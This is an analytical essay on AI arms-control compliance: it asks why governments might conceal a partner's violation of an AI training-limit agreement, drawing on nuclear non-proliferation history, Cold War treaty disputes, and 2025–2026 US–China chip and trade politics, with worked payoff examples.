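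The case shows that commercial ties can affect the evidence as well as the decision. Commerce had to ask Nvidia for its sales records to find out where the chips had gone. Nvidia has since deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Inspectors who track chips under an AI treaty would probably need similar help from manufacturers, which could lose customers if the inspectors found a violation. A chipmaker could slow an investigation without lying, by handing over records late or in a form that takes months to analyse. Treaty drafters could reduce this problem by requiring manufacturers to report every large sale routinely, before anyone suspects a particular buyer.

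### The chip rule of November 2026

Governments sometimes act despite the risk of losing trade, as Washington did when it tightened its chip rules in November 2026. The new rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This closed much of the legal route that Megaspeed's business had depended on. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

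The rule covered more of China's computing power than a crackdown on smugglers could have. Before it appeared, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggling, according to The Straits Times.

China's Commerce Ministry responded that the restrictions violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of unspecified countermeasures. But on 24 November, a day after the Megaspeed listing, it extended the suspension of its minerals ban three days before the suspension was due to expire. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines then agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft. The trade war that Lutnick reportedly predicted had not started by early December.

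His warning may still prove right, because China can wait. Other parts of the truce expire on 10 January, and Zhao Minghao of Fudan University described Beijing as keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further. China also had its own reasons to stay calm, including a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China had probably planned the minerals extension before the latest developments in the chip dispute. The US administration also acted in unusual political circumstances, just after losing the midterm elections and while newspapers were covering Megaspeed almost daily.

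Beijing was, by its own account, the injured party in this dispute. It made a fairly mild accusation through a ministry but did not take the countermeasures it had threatened. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, explained that American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. This allowed Beijing to complain about the rule without saying that Trump had personally broken his word. The episode suggests that commercial ties may discourage a government from acting on an accusation more than from making one.

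Trade can also give the accuser leverage, because Chinese AI developers want American chips. One of them, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose a threat to cut off chips raised r, the chance that an accusation reverses the violation, from 0.4 to 0.5. A higher r raises the expected gain from accusing and makes a failed accusation less likely, so D in the earlier formula would rise from 52 to 65. Even with K at 16 instead of 10, the accusation threshold would then be 36/65, or about 0.55, slightly below the baseline of 0.58. But the accuser would have to be willing to stop the sales, and Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby against that.

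## Fear that an accusation would start a race

Besides fearing the loss of trade with the accused partner, a government may worry about how other governments will react to an accusation. They have held back their own AI work on the understanding that their partners were doing the same, and they would learn from the accusation that at least one partner was not. If they respond by cheating too, the accuser suffers the loss called L in the earlier calculation. The evidence on this fear comes from a formal model and a study of how the United States handled other countries' secret nuclear programmes. Applying either to AI requires inference.

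### How exposing one violation can cause others

Most research on treaties assumes that exposing violations helps, because it brings shame or punishment on the violator and reassures everyone else that they would hear about any cheating. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), the political scientists Carnegie and Carson accept that this is often true, but argue that exposing one violation can also cause more, in two ways.

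The first is called the pessimism mechanism. People obey many rules partly because they think nearly everyone else does and would disapprove if they didn't. Studies of youth gangs, tax returns and other subjects have found that when violations are hard to see, people underestimate how common they are and feel more pressure to comply. A government that learns cheating is widespread may likewise conclude that breaking the rule would harm its reputation less than it had thought. The effect should be largest when a rule is new and has few followers. It disappears if governments already assume that cheating is common.

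The second, the threat mechanism, requires only one dangerous violation. A state whose neighbour is secretly building a weapon may want the same weapon for protection, but it will act only if it finds out. This mechanism matters less for human rights treaties, for example, because one government's breach seldom endangers another.

### The game move by move

Carnegie and Carson's model has three players: a potential violator, an enforcer with good intelligence, and a third state that stands for the rest of the world.

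1. The violator learns whether it would gain a lot or a little from breaking the rule, and decides whether to break it. The enforcer sees what it does, but the third state does not.
2. If the violator has broken the rule, the enforcer learns how severely it can punish the violator. It then publishes its evidence or hides it.
3. If the enforcer publishes, the violator either returns to compliance and escapes punishment, or carries on and accepts the punishment.
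4. The third state decides whether to break the rule as well. If the enforcer has published, it knows what happened. If not, it can't tell whether there was anything to publish.

The violator and the third state each gain something by breaking the rule, and gain more if the other has broken it too, because breaking it lets them defend themselves. Both also value the rule itself, and they value it more when more states comply. The enforcer only wants as many states as possible to comply, and hiding evidence leaves it slightly worse off.

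Suppose each complying state is worth 10 to the enforcer and hiding evidence costs it 1. These invented numbers give the following results:

| Situation | Publish | Hide |
|---|---|---|
| The violator would stop if exposed | 20 | 9 |
| The violator would not stop, and the third state would comply anyway | 10 | 9 |
| The violator would not stop, and the third state would copy it only if it found out | 0 | 9 |
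| The violator would not stop, and the third state would cheat anyway | 0 | −1 |

The enforcer does better by hiding a violation only when it cannot reverse the violation and exposing it would lead a third state to cheat as well.

Hiding a violation works only if the third state finds the enforcer's silence reassuring. In their online appendix, Carnegie and Carson show that the enforcer never hides anything if the third state can work out for itself what the violator will do. Even when it can't, it will be suspicious of silence. Suppose it believes that the other state would comply in 80 cases out of 100 and cheat in 20. In half of those 20, the enforcer could force the state to stop and would therefore publish the violation. The third state then hears nothing in 90 cases, of which 10 involve a hidden violation.

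If the third state loses five times as much by complying alongside a secret cheat as it gains by complying alongside an honest partner, it complies when it expects honesty in 80 cases and secret cheating in 10, because 80 × 1 is more than 10 × 5. If it expects honesty in only 60 cases and secret cheating in 20, it cheats, because 60 × 1 is less than 20 × 5, even though nobody has exposed anything.

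Carnegie and Carson expect that if the enforcer repeatedly hides violations, other states will gradually learn of them from their own sources and stop trusting its silence, though they only sketch this extension of the model. The enforcer also cannot credibly promise to reveal every violation, which is the same problem O'Neill saw in promises to accuse. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less discretion might avoid the problem.

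### Thirteen secret nuclear programmes

To test the model, Carnegie and Carson used declassified American records to study US decisions about other countries' nuclear programmes. They began with existing lists of states that had sought nuclear weapons. They kept programmes that were active after 1967, when the rule against new nuclear arsenals was taking shape, and that the state had not revealed by a test or an announcement. They left out Iran because its case was still open, Yugoslavia because key documents remained secret, and Syria because Washington knew no more than other governments. That left 13 cases in 12 countries, with Iraq counted twice.

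For each case, they coded whether US officials privately expected the programme to stop under pressure, and the risk that other states would follow. They rated this risk high if officials expected more than one other state to respond with nuclear weapons, or if the programme dated from the rule's fragile first decade. They also recorded whether the US government shared or concealed what it knew. Sharing included private briefings to other governments and authorised leaks, so a case could count as publicised without any public accusation.

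| | Officials expected the programme to stop | Officials did not expect it to stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk that others would follow** | Algeria, Libya: publicised | Brazil, Argentina: publicised |
| **High risk that others would follow** | North Korea, Taiwan, South Korea, Iraq after 1990: publicised | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990: concealed |

All five concealed programmes and all eight publicised ones fit the prediction. However, Carnegie and Carson call Pakistan "overdetermined", meaning that other motives could also explain the silence.

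The theory's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scholars who built the theory also coded the cases. Officials who don't want a confrontation also have a reason to predict that pressure will fail. Brazil and Argentina are the only cases in which Washington expected pressure to fail but did not much fear a race. Without them, the table would fit equally well with a simpler theory that governments expose the programmes they think they can stop and keep quiet about the rest.

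Four of the five concealed programmes also belonged to states that were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time. Iraq was the exception, so it is the only case in which the United States hid a treaty partner's violation.

India openly exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful, so Washington could conceal only its judgement of the test. US intelligence privately predicted that India would go on to make weapons in secret. The State Department told its embassy to answer journalists in a "low-key" tone, and American diplomats later reminded India that they had not criticised it in public. An internal review concluded that the nonproliferation system could survive such an event because its members "can pretend nothing has happened". A government could treat a suspicious data centre the same way. Everyone might see the building in satellite photographs, but only a few officials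 would know what their analysts thought was going on inside.

### Israel in 1969

Israel had pledged repeatedly since 1965 that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a US assistant secretary of defence, was negotiating the sale of Phantom fighter jets with Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin. Rabin thought "introduce" meant testing a weapon or officially acknowledging it, while Warnke thought having all the parts was enough. The sale went ahead with each government keeping its own interpretation (Burr and Cohen, 2014, *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 that Israeli Nuclear Program is...*, a collection of declassified records).

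By February 1969 Warnke believed that Israel had in practice become a nuclear power. He urged the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, to press Israel hard, starting with an approach by President Nixon. Laird pursued the matter, and in April Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a secret study of the options. Kissinger excluded the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, perhaps because he worried that its director would side with Laird.

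The State Department and the Pentagon agreed that Israel should sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and promise not to make nuclear weapons. They differed over how quickly to threaten its arms supplies. On 14 July Laird's deputy, David Packard, warned that failing to apply pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

Kissinger explained his reasoning in a draft memorandum to Nixon dated 19 July. He thought the United States could get Israel's attention only by withholding something it badly needed, such as the jets. But if Israel complained publicly, Washington would have to give a reason. Kissinger wanted to avoid that because, as he wrote in a passage quoted in Israel365 News' *Declassified Nixon-era Documents Show US Eager to Curb Israeli Nuclear Ambitions*, "we will be the ones to make Israel's possession of nuclear weapons public".

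He considered public knowledge "almost as dangerous as possession itself". US officials feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for protection under Soviet nuclear weapons, and that Moscow would find it harder to refuse once Israel's arsenal was an established fact. They also feared that Arab states might eventually build their own weapons. These fears are examples of the threat mechanism. Officials also described the pessimism mechanism, though not by that name. A State Department memorandum predicted that if Israel's capability became known, other capable countries would be more likely to choose nuclear weapons and less likely to sign the treaty.

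The Soviet Union probably knew roughly what Israel was doing. But according to Fox News' *Newly Released Documents Show Nixon White House Concerns About Israeli Nukes*, US officials suspected that Moscow might "have an incentive not to know", because it might not want to pay for an Arab effort to catch up. Both superpowers therefore had a reason not to raise the subject.

*Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (Kissinger, 1969) also gives the case against secrecy. Secrecy would make the United States complicit and leave "an indefensible record" for a government that claimed to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, and Israel could indirectly reveal what it had without breaking its pledge. Kissinger nevertheless concluded that, since Washington could not control the programme, the one thing it might achieve was to persuade Israel to keep its weapons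 secret. Officials preparing a study for him were uncomfortable with this aim and suggested that, for the record, the government might not want to state it, "not even to ourselves".

Nixon let officials question Rabin but would not let them use the jets as leverage. On 26 September he met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone. Later documents suggest that she promised not to test or declare a weapon and that the White House agreed to stop pressing her, according to *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) from the National Security Archive, a research institute that obtains secret US records. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel had no intention of signing the treaty. Having decided not to confront Israel, the White House then ended the annual American visits to the Israeli reactor at Dimona, which had provided some of the evidence. It did not tell lower-level officials, who were still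 trying to arrange another visit that June.

The secret soon leaked. In July 1970 *The New York Times* reported that the United States assumed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one. Officials had expected leaks and relied on the difference between a newspaper story and an official statement. Five years later, when a congressman asked what the State Department knew, it declined to say it was certain Israel had the bomb. Its officials feared that such an answer, if leaked, "would have the effect of fact".

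The documents show Kissinger's reasoning clearly, but the decision was Nixon's. Burr and Cohen found no evidence of whether the memorandum reached him in any form, and no record of his meeting with Meir seems to exist in either country's archives. Nixon also had other reasons to stay silent. Kissinger warned that withholding the jets would bring "enormous political pressure" at home, and in February Nixon had forbidden officials from planning to press other countries to join the treaty. The case therefore shows that fear of a race was a serious argument inside the White House, but not that it was what persuaded Nixon.

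### Two programmes that Washington exposed

Exposing Brazil's nuclear programme did not start a race. By 1983 US intelligence had concluded that Brazil could produce highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s, and officials expected it to resist any pressure, as Israel had. But the only likely imitator was Argentina, which had been discussing nuclear matters with Brazil on and off since 1967 and did not think its neighbour meant to build a bomb. Washington did not hide what it knew. American pressure annoyed both countries so much that they began to cooperate on nuclear technology, and Brazil dismantled its programme in 1990.

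South Korea's nuclear weapons programme, which the United States had discovered by 1975, was more likely to start a race, and American officials feared how Japan and North Korea would react. But they were confident that they could stop the programme. The United States was South Korea's biggest trading partner and its military protector, and it threatened to withhold loans for nuclear power and $225 million a year in military aid. Officials quietly consulted the countries that might supply nuclear equipment and leaked the story to newspapers, but did not openly criticise their ally. South Korea suspended talks on a reprocessing plant in January 1976 and the whole programme that December.

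### Were these silences only favours to friends?

Israel was a close partner of the United States, and the United States needed Pakistan during the Soviet war in Afghanistan, so Washington may simply have been protecting its partners. Exposing a partner also had more serious consequences from the late 1970s, when US law began to require sanctions for some nuclear activities.

Carnegie and Carson reply that India and Iraq were not US allies, yet Washington hid their programmes too, and that its relations with Pakistan and South Africa varied considerably over the period. Washington did not give the same protection to South Korea and Taiwan, which were close partners. They concede that friendship may have mattered in some cases but do not accept that it explains the whole pattern.

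The reply is only partly convincing. Iraq was not an ally, but the United States favoured it in its war with Iran in the 1980s, so Washington had a reason to avoid embarrassing it. South Korea is a better counterexample, because the alliance affected how Washington spoke up but did not stop it from doing so.

Carnegie and Carson also consider whether the United States stayed silent to avoid looking powerless. They find almost no discussion of this motive in the documents, and it would not explain why the United States publicised programmes in Brazil and Argentina that it did not expect to stop.

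### Who would react to an accusation over AI

Under an AI agreement, the equivalent of the third state would include other governments that had limited their own training runs. They would learn from the accusation that a partner was gaining an advantage over them despite the agreement. Any agreement would be new, as the rule against nuclear weapons was in 1969, so one prominent violation could convince them that it had never worked.

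Companies in the accuser's own country would react too. Their government would have told them that foreign competitors faced the same limits. Once it announced that this was untrue, they would ask for permission to resume large training runs. They already own the chips, so they could start one much sooner than Egypt could have built a bomb.

An accusation would give legislators who had opposed the agreement their best argument against it. They could demand withdrawal, or refuse to pay for inspections under a treaty that the government said a partner was breaking. Ministers might want to accuse the partner to save the agreement, but expect their own parliament to end it if they did. Carnegie and Carson's model does not include companies or parliaments, though they name domestic politics as a subject for further research.

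Another government could also misjudge how serious the violation was. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, compares AI with nuclear deterrence. The United States and Russia both know that radar would detect a missile launch, but governments must rely on experts to interpret signs of dangerous AI, and those experts disagree. This uncertainty makes it easier to stay silent about a violation, because other governments can't readily check for themselves. It also means an official accusation could change their minds more than any satellite photograph would.

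In Carnegie and Carson's account, an enforcer publicizes a violation when the violator can still be stopped, so the speed of AI development matters. A government that feared a race should disclose the violation in the third week of the hypothetical ten-week training run but stay silent in the eleventh, because a finished model is harder to undo than a run in progress. A partner that understood this would try to finish training quickly.

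Rapid progress could also reduce the harm from one violation, because a model trained this year may be outdated in two years. But that helps only if the violator doesn't use the model to start the next secret training run. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI lists how fast advantages erode and capability thresholds that could upset deterrence among the characteristics that matter most. Waiting for a partner's advantage to fade would be dangerous if the partner were close to such a threshold.

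The model fits AI best when the violator is an ally. Suppose the United States learns that the undeclared training run is taking place in a friendly country and that China hasn't noticed. The ally's AI system does not threaten the United States much, but China might abandon the agreement if it found out. American officials would then be in nearly the same position as Kissinger, and would probably ask the ally to keep quiet.

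### When the government that finds the violation is also its target

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), the best-known recent proposal for an AI agreement, recommends that the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The delay is meant to let both countries make their systems safe without fearing that the other will race ahead, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post from the same month.

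Carnegie and Carson's result does not carry over directly to a deal between the United States and China, because their enforcer would rather have one violator than two. That preference was plausible for the United States in 1969, since Israel's bomb was not aimed at it. If either country cheated on an AI deal, the one that found out would be both the enforcer and the state in danger. If it hid its evidence and kept complying, the only violator would be its rival. Carnegie and Carson note that states that care most about defending themselves may want as much information about violations as possible.

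In a second invented example, mutual compliance is worth 20 to the government that finds the violation, an open race is worth −5, and complying while its rival pulls ahead is worth −20. Suppose the government is sure of its evidence. If an accusation stops the violation with probability r and otherwise starts an open race, accusing is worth 20r − 5(1 − r), or 25r − 5. This is never less than −5, so accusing is always better than doing nothing, which is worth −20. Fear of a race is therefore no longer a reason for the government to stay silent and keep complying.

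This changes if the government thinks a race could end in losing control of AI. If an open race is worth −30 instead of −5, an accusation is worth 50r − 30, and doing nothing is better whenever r is below 0.2. So the leaders most worried about AI could be the most willing to tolerate a rival's violation.

A government that will accept neither a race nor falling behind can say nothing and secretly match the violation. It might allow one trusted company to do an undeclared training run in an ordinary-looking data centre. This has several advantages over an accusation. Other countries and most domestic companies keep complying. The rival doesn't learn that it has been caught, so it has less reason to speed up, and the intelligence source stays safe. The government also avoids a trade dispute.

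Suppose that secretly matching the violation leads to a roughly equal contest, worth 6 to the government because everyone else is still holding back, but carries a 25 per cent chance of exposure, which is worth −10. Silent matching is then worth 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = 2. An accusation is worth 25r − 5, so it is better only if r is above 0.28. The government should therefore accuse its rival at the earlier baseline of r = 0.4, but silently match the violation if r falls to 0.2, perhaps because the training run has finished.

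Whether governments would behave this way is uncertain. Carnegie and Carson cite the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who notes in his research on mutual restraint between enemies that states may play down a rival's violations to avoid a cycle of retaliation. Roberts feared that states would remain in arms control treaties while starting secret programmes. Neither is an example of a government matching a violation that it had chosen to hide, and successful examples would be hard to find. A government could also secretly sabotage the run, as the United States and Israel reportedly did with Iran's uranium centrifuges. This might restore compliance without publicity, but if the partner discovered it, the quarrel could be worse than one over an accusation.

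Silent matching is especially dangerous when the evidence is weak. In the invented case, the 70 per cent estimate leaves a 30 per cent chance that the partner is innocent. A mistaken accusation would be embarrassing, but the partner could answer it by opening the data centre to inspectors. If the government instead starts a secret training run to match a violation that never happened, it becomes the first to break the agreement, and the partner can't correct the error because it hasn't heard the accusation. The partner's intelligence service may then notice the run and recommend matching it. Both governments could end up training forbidden models while telling their parliaments that the agreement was working.

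## Leaders who have staked their name on an AI deal

A leader who has told parliament that an agreement is working has a further reason not to accuse the partner of breaking it, because the accusation would show she was wrong. Much of the political damage would fall on her and her party rather than the country, so she may stay silent even when the country would gain from an accusation. The evidence on this, none of which concerns a broken AI treaty, comes from two arms control disputes between Washington and Moscow and from how the United States has handled complaints about Chinese companies and hackers since its 2025 trade truce with China.

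### How a leader's stake reaches the decision

Suppose a prime minister negotiated an AI agreement herself, signed it in front of cameras and won an election partly because of it. If she accuses the partner of a violation two years later, she admits that she misjudged the partner. The opposition, which voted against the agreement, will quote her old speeches against her. The partner may also cancel the next summit, where she had hoped to settle a tariff dispute.

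In the earlier calculation, these harms add to K, the harm from making any accusation. If S is the part she bears personally, the baseline threshold becomes (30 + S)/52. The analysts' 70 per cent estimate is no longer enough for her to accuse once S exceeds 6.4, and no evidence is enough once S exceeds 22.

Her stake also makes silence riskier, since voters will be harder on a leader who hid the failure of her own agreement. With S at 10, her threshold is 0.77. If her stake also doubles X, the damage from being found out, from 20 to 40, the threshold falls to 0.65 and she should accuse after all. She may not see it that way, because an accusation hurts her this month, while the cover-up may come out after she has left office.

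Her officials know this too. An analyst who expects a finding to be unwelcome can write "possible" instead of "probable", or hold the report back for one more source. If three offices each take five points off an estimate of 70 per cent, the prime minister sees 55 per cent, just below the baseline threshold of 58 per cent. Nobody has told an outright lie, and she can honestly say the intelligence was too weak. Kissinger had to press his analysts for convenient missile estimates, but a leader whose wishes are well known may get convenient estimates without asking.

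### Why a first AI agreement would be personal

Responsibility for an old treaty is spread over many people. Barack Obama was the fifth president to hold office under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Because he had not signed it himself, a Russian violation did not make him look foolish for agreeing to it. Responsibility for a first AI agreement would fall on one or two leaders. The agreement would also have no record of success, so a violation in its second year could look like proof that the idea was naive.

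Heads of government would probably make an AI agreement, as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping did with the current dialogue on AI, and they would probably tie it to other issues. The September summit that produced the AI incident channel also brought promises of faster work on military crisis communications and further cooperation through a Board of Trade, according to CBS News. Open Magazine's *US-China Extend Trade Truce* (2026) reported that the two governments extended their trade truce at the same meeting. If a later summit produced limits on training runs, a president who accused Xi of breaking them would also risk the trade arrangements, which he might care about more.

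### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to defend their whole territory against ballistic missiles. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward, because a large radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors. The Soviet Union took five to seven years to build such large radars, so the rule was supposed to give each side years of warning before the other could build a forbidden defence.

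In July 1983 US intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Its receiver building grew to about 270 feet high and 500 feet long, according to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018). The radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east. Construction had probably begun in 1981 or 1982, so even a building of that size had escaped notice for a year or more.

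The United States first complained a few months later in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's private forum. The Soviet delegation replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and that nobody could judge its purpose until it was switched on. On 31 January 1984 President Ronald Reagan reported to Congress that it "almost certainly" violated the treaty. He dropped the qualification in February 1985. By December of that year his administration was also suggesting, on less solid grounds, that the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide defence. NATO allies agreed that the radar was illegal but were unimpressed by the larger charge.

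Reagan had little stake in the ABM Treaty, which Richard Nixon had signed. In March 1983, four months before the discovery, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme aimed at the kind of defence the treaty prohibited. Evidence of Soviet cheating helped him argue for the programme, and his officials toured allied capitals arguing both that the Soviets had cheated and that the programme was needed.

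Moscow tried for years to bargain, offering to stop building if the United States stopped work on its own radars in Greenland and Britain, and later to turn the site into an international space centre. Washington insisted on demolition. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted a "clear violation". Shevardnadze claimed that the new leadership had needed four years to discover the truth. Koch and colleagues do not believe him, since in 1987 he had co-signed a memorandum on how to negotiate about the radar. But the admission was presumably easier because the decision to build the radar predated his and Gorbachev's time in office.

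Reagan acquired a stake in a deal late in his presidency. In March 1987 his administration called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones. Nine months later he and Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles while the radar was still standing. Yet on 2 December, six days before the ceremony, the administration sent Congress another report that repeated the charge about the radar and added a new one, about missile-defence equipment that the Soviet Union had moved to Gomel. The coming summit softened Reagan's response to the violation, but he still reported it. The charge was nearly four years old by then and Congress required the reports, so repeating it was easier than staying quiet.

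### The Russian cruise missile

The INF Treaty, signed by Reagan and Gorbachev, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, as well as flight tests of them. American officials told *The New York Times* in January 2014 that Russia had begun testing a forbidden cruise missile as early as 2008.

Dan Coats, Trump's director of national intelligence, later explained how Russia had disguised the programme. The treaty allowed a country to fire a missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant to be launched from ships or aircraft. Russia first tested its missile from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Either kind of test could pass as legal by itself. To see the violation, an analyst had to recognise that both used the same missile.

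The officials told the newspaper that there was a clear compliance concern by the end of 2011. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, raised it with the Russians in May 2013. They answered that they had looked into the matter and considered it closed. The United States briefed its NATO allies in January 2014, and the press reported the story that month. In July, the State Department formally declared Russia in violation, and Obama wrote to Vladimir Putin about it.

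Obama had staked his name on arms control in general. In Prague in April 2009 he set out the goal of a world without nuclear weapons and said that "violations must be punished". A year later he signed New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces, which needed 67 votes in the Senate and received 71. In June 2013, a month after Gottemoeller's first complaint, he proposed cutting those forces by up to another third. A public accusation during these years would have helped senators who thought Russia could not be trusted with any treaty. By July 2014 he had less to protect, because Russia had annexed Crimea and further cuts were no longer expected.

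### Did the stake or the evidence make the difference?

The dates fit the idea that an invested president accuses late and a sceptical one accuses early.

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | Russian cruise missile |
|---|---|---|
| President's attitude | Sceptical of the treaty | Committed to arms control |
| Clear concern in Washington | July 1983 | End of 2011 |
| First complaint to Moscow | Within a few months | After about 17 months |
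| Official finding | After 6 months (hedged) and about 18 months (firm) | After about 31 months |

But the evidence in the two cases differed at least as much as the presidents did. The ABM Treaty's rule concerned where a radar stood and which way it faced, and a satellite photograph showed both. According to Koch and colleagues, US agencies agreed from the start that the radar was a violation, though they disagreed about its purpose. The missile's true range and launcher became clear only after several tests over a period of years. The United States did not name the missile publicly until 2017, presumably to protect its sources, so until then Russia could complain that nobody had told it what it was accused of.

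If the tests did begin in 2008, Obama's hopes also cannot explain why the United States said nothing at first, because George W. Bush was still president. Bush had taken the country out of the ABM Treaty and had no sentimental attachment to arms control. His administration still made no public complaint about the missile, most likely because it had not yet worked out what it was seeing.

Still, Reagan's administration did not always need evidence as clear as a 270-foot building to make an accusation. It accused Moscow over "Yellow Rain" with a case that many allies found muddled. The 17 months before Gottemoeller's first complaint are also hard to explain by weak evidence alone, since a private question needs much less proof than a formal finding. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much of the delay came from each cause. The evidence probably determined how early Washington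 could have accused Russia, and Obama's stake may have added to the delay after that.

### The charge that Washington protects the process

The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, treats such delays as a habit. Its co-founder, Keith Payne, writes in the foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Dodge argues that leaders of democracies become invested in existing agreements as soon as they are elected, because no government wants to tell voters that they are less safe than before. The problem is worse if the government that signed the agreement is still in office. She recommends that presidents put less political capital into arms control and celebrate signatures less, which is sensible even for those who support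 treaties.

Dodge, who is not one of them, concludes that the United States would probably be safer without arms control treaties as it has practised them so far, and she sees no reason to hurry into another. An institute with that outlook will tend to notice the cases that went badly. But its earlier study, by Koch and colleagues, describes Washington pressing Moscow over Krasnoyarsk for six years.

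Another exception appears in a State Department fact sheet from June 2023, cited in Dodge's notes, on American countermeasures against Russia for violating New START. Joe Biden had extended that treaty within weeks of taking office, which gave him a stake in it, but his administration still declared Russia in breach in January 2023. The accusation was easy to make because Russia had openly refused inspections and its invasion of Ukraine had left little of the relationship to protect. Payne's "typically" therefore seems too strong. The reluctance he describes is more plausible when the evidence is arguable and the leader still hopes for something from the partner.

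In August 2014, days after the formal finding on the cruise missile, the nuclear policy analyst James Acton defended the treaty in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (Acton, 2014). He accepted the accusation and did not argue for silence, but he opposed calls for Washington to retaliate by leaving this treaty or others. The United States could already put intermediate-range missiles on ships and aircraft, so it gained nothing from a right to base them on land. Russia had complained for a decade that the treaty denied it weapons it needed. If Washington withdrew, Moscow would be free to deploy its missile and could blame the Americans. Acton also wanted to keep New START because its inspections were the best American source on Russia's nuclear modernisation.

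He proposed giving Russia about six months to correct the violation. If it did not, the United States would test JLENS, a system of tethered airships that carry radars, in an Eastern European country. If Russia deployed the missile, the United States would later station JLENS there. The aim was to deny Russia any military advantage it stood to gain.

The United States never tried the plan. In October 2015 one of the airships broke loose in Maryland and drifted into Pennsylvania, and the programme did not recover. Russia had deployed the missile by early 2017, and kept it after the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

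Acton's argument shows that a leader can have good public reasons to protect an agreement after a violation, but a leader who is only protecting her reputation can give the same reasons. Her next steps are better evidence of her motive. Someone following Acton would state the violation, set a deadline and pay for a defence against it. That approach also needs time. Russia took years to go from testing a missile to deploying it, but the partner in the invented case could start using its new model soon after the ten-week run ended.

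### Complaints about China during the trade truce

The recent American record on hacking and export controls shows how officials behave when their president has a deal with China to protect. Trump and Xi agreed their trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. On 3 December the *Financial Times*, citing several US officials and others familiar with the matter, reported that Washington had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against telephone companies, to avoid derailing the truce. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce*). According to Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025), the Treasury declined to comment on the pause, though an unnamed official insisted that trade relations would not compromise national security. The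 halt is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

In an August 2025 advisory, US security agencies and their allies linked the hacking to Chinese companies that serve the ministry and the army. Axios overlooked this advisory when it went further and wrote that the administration had not yet responded to the campaign in public. If the *Financial Times* was right, the truce stopped the penalty after the accusation was already public. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Axios that earlier administrations had also commonly toned down both words and actions against China during economic negotiations.

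Something similar happened three weeks later with computer chips. The US Trade Representative formally accused China of unfair practices in the industry, but the US government put off any additional tariffs until at least mid-2027, according to Bloomberg's *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* (2025).

The Entity List makes it harder for officials to accuse a company without penalizing it, because a listing both names the company as a risk and restricts its supplies. Reuters reported in June 2026, in *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, that an interagency committee had approved the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the list, but the Commerce Department had not published the additions. A year earlier, a senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's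 military and had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies. Dozens of other Chinese firms, identified as risks for selling restricted Nvidia chips to universities, also stayed off the list.

Unnamed sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions. His bureau did not explain the gap in listings, and said only that it used many tools, including the list, every day. The gap lasted until the Megaspeed listing in November. From 2018 to 2024, by contrast, the department added names every 35 days on average, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026).

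It is less clear that a leader's personal stake caused this. Koren and Spicher write that after the Busan summit the department paused export control actions affecting China. It also suspended for a year a rule that had extended the list's restrictions to an estimated 20,000 more companies there. These steps look like a policy of keeping the truce, which fear of Chinese retaliation could explain even if nobody was thinking of Trump's reputation. Nobody in the Reuters report says that Trump ordered the delay. In the Megaspeed case he reportedly approved action that his Commerce Department then failed to take, so subordinates may be more anxious to protect a leader's deal than the leader is.

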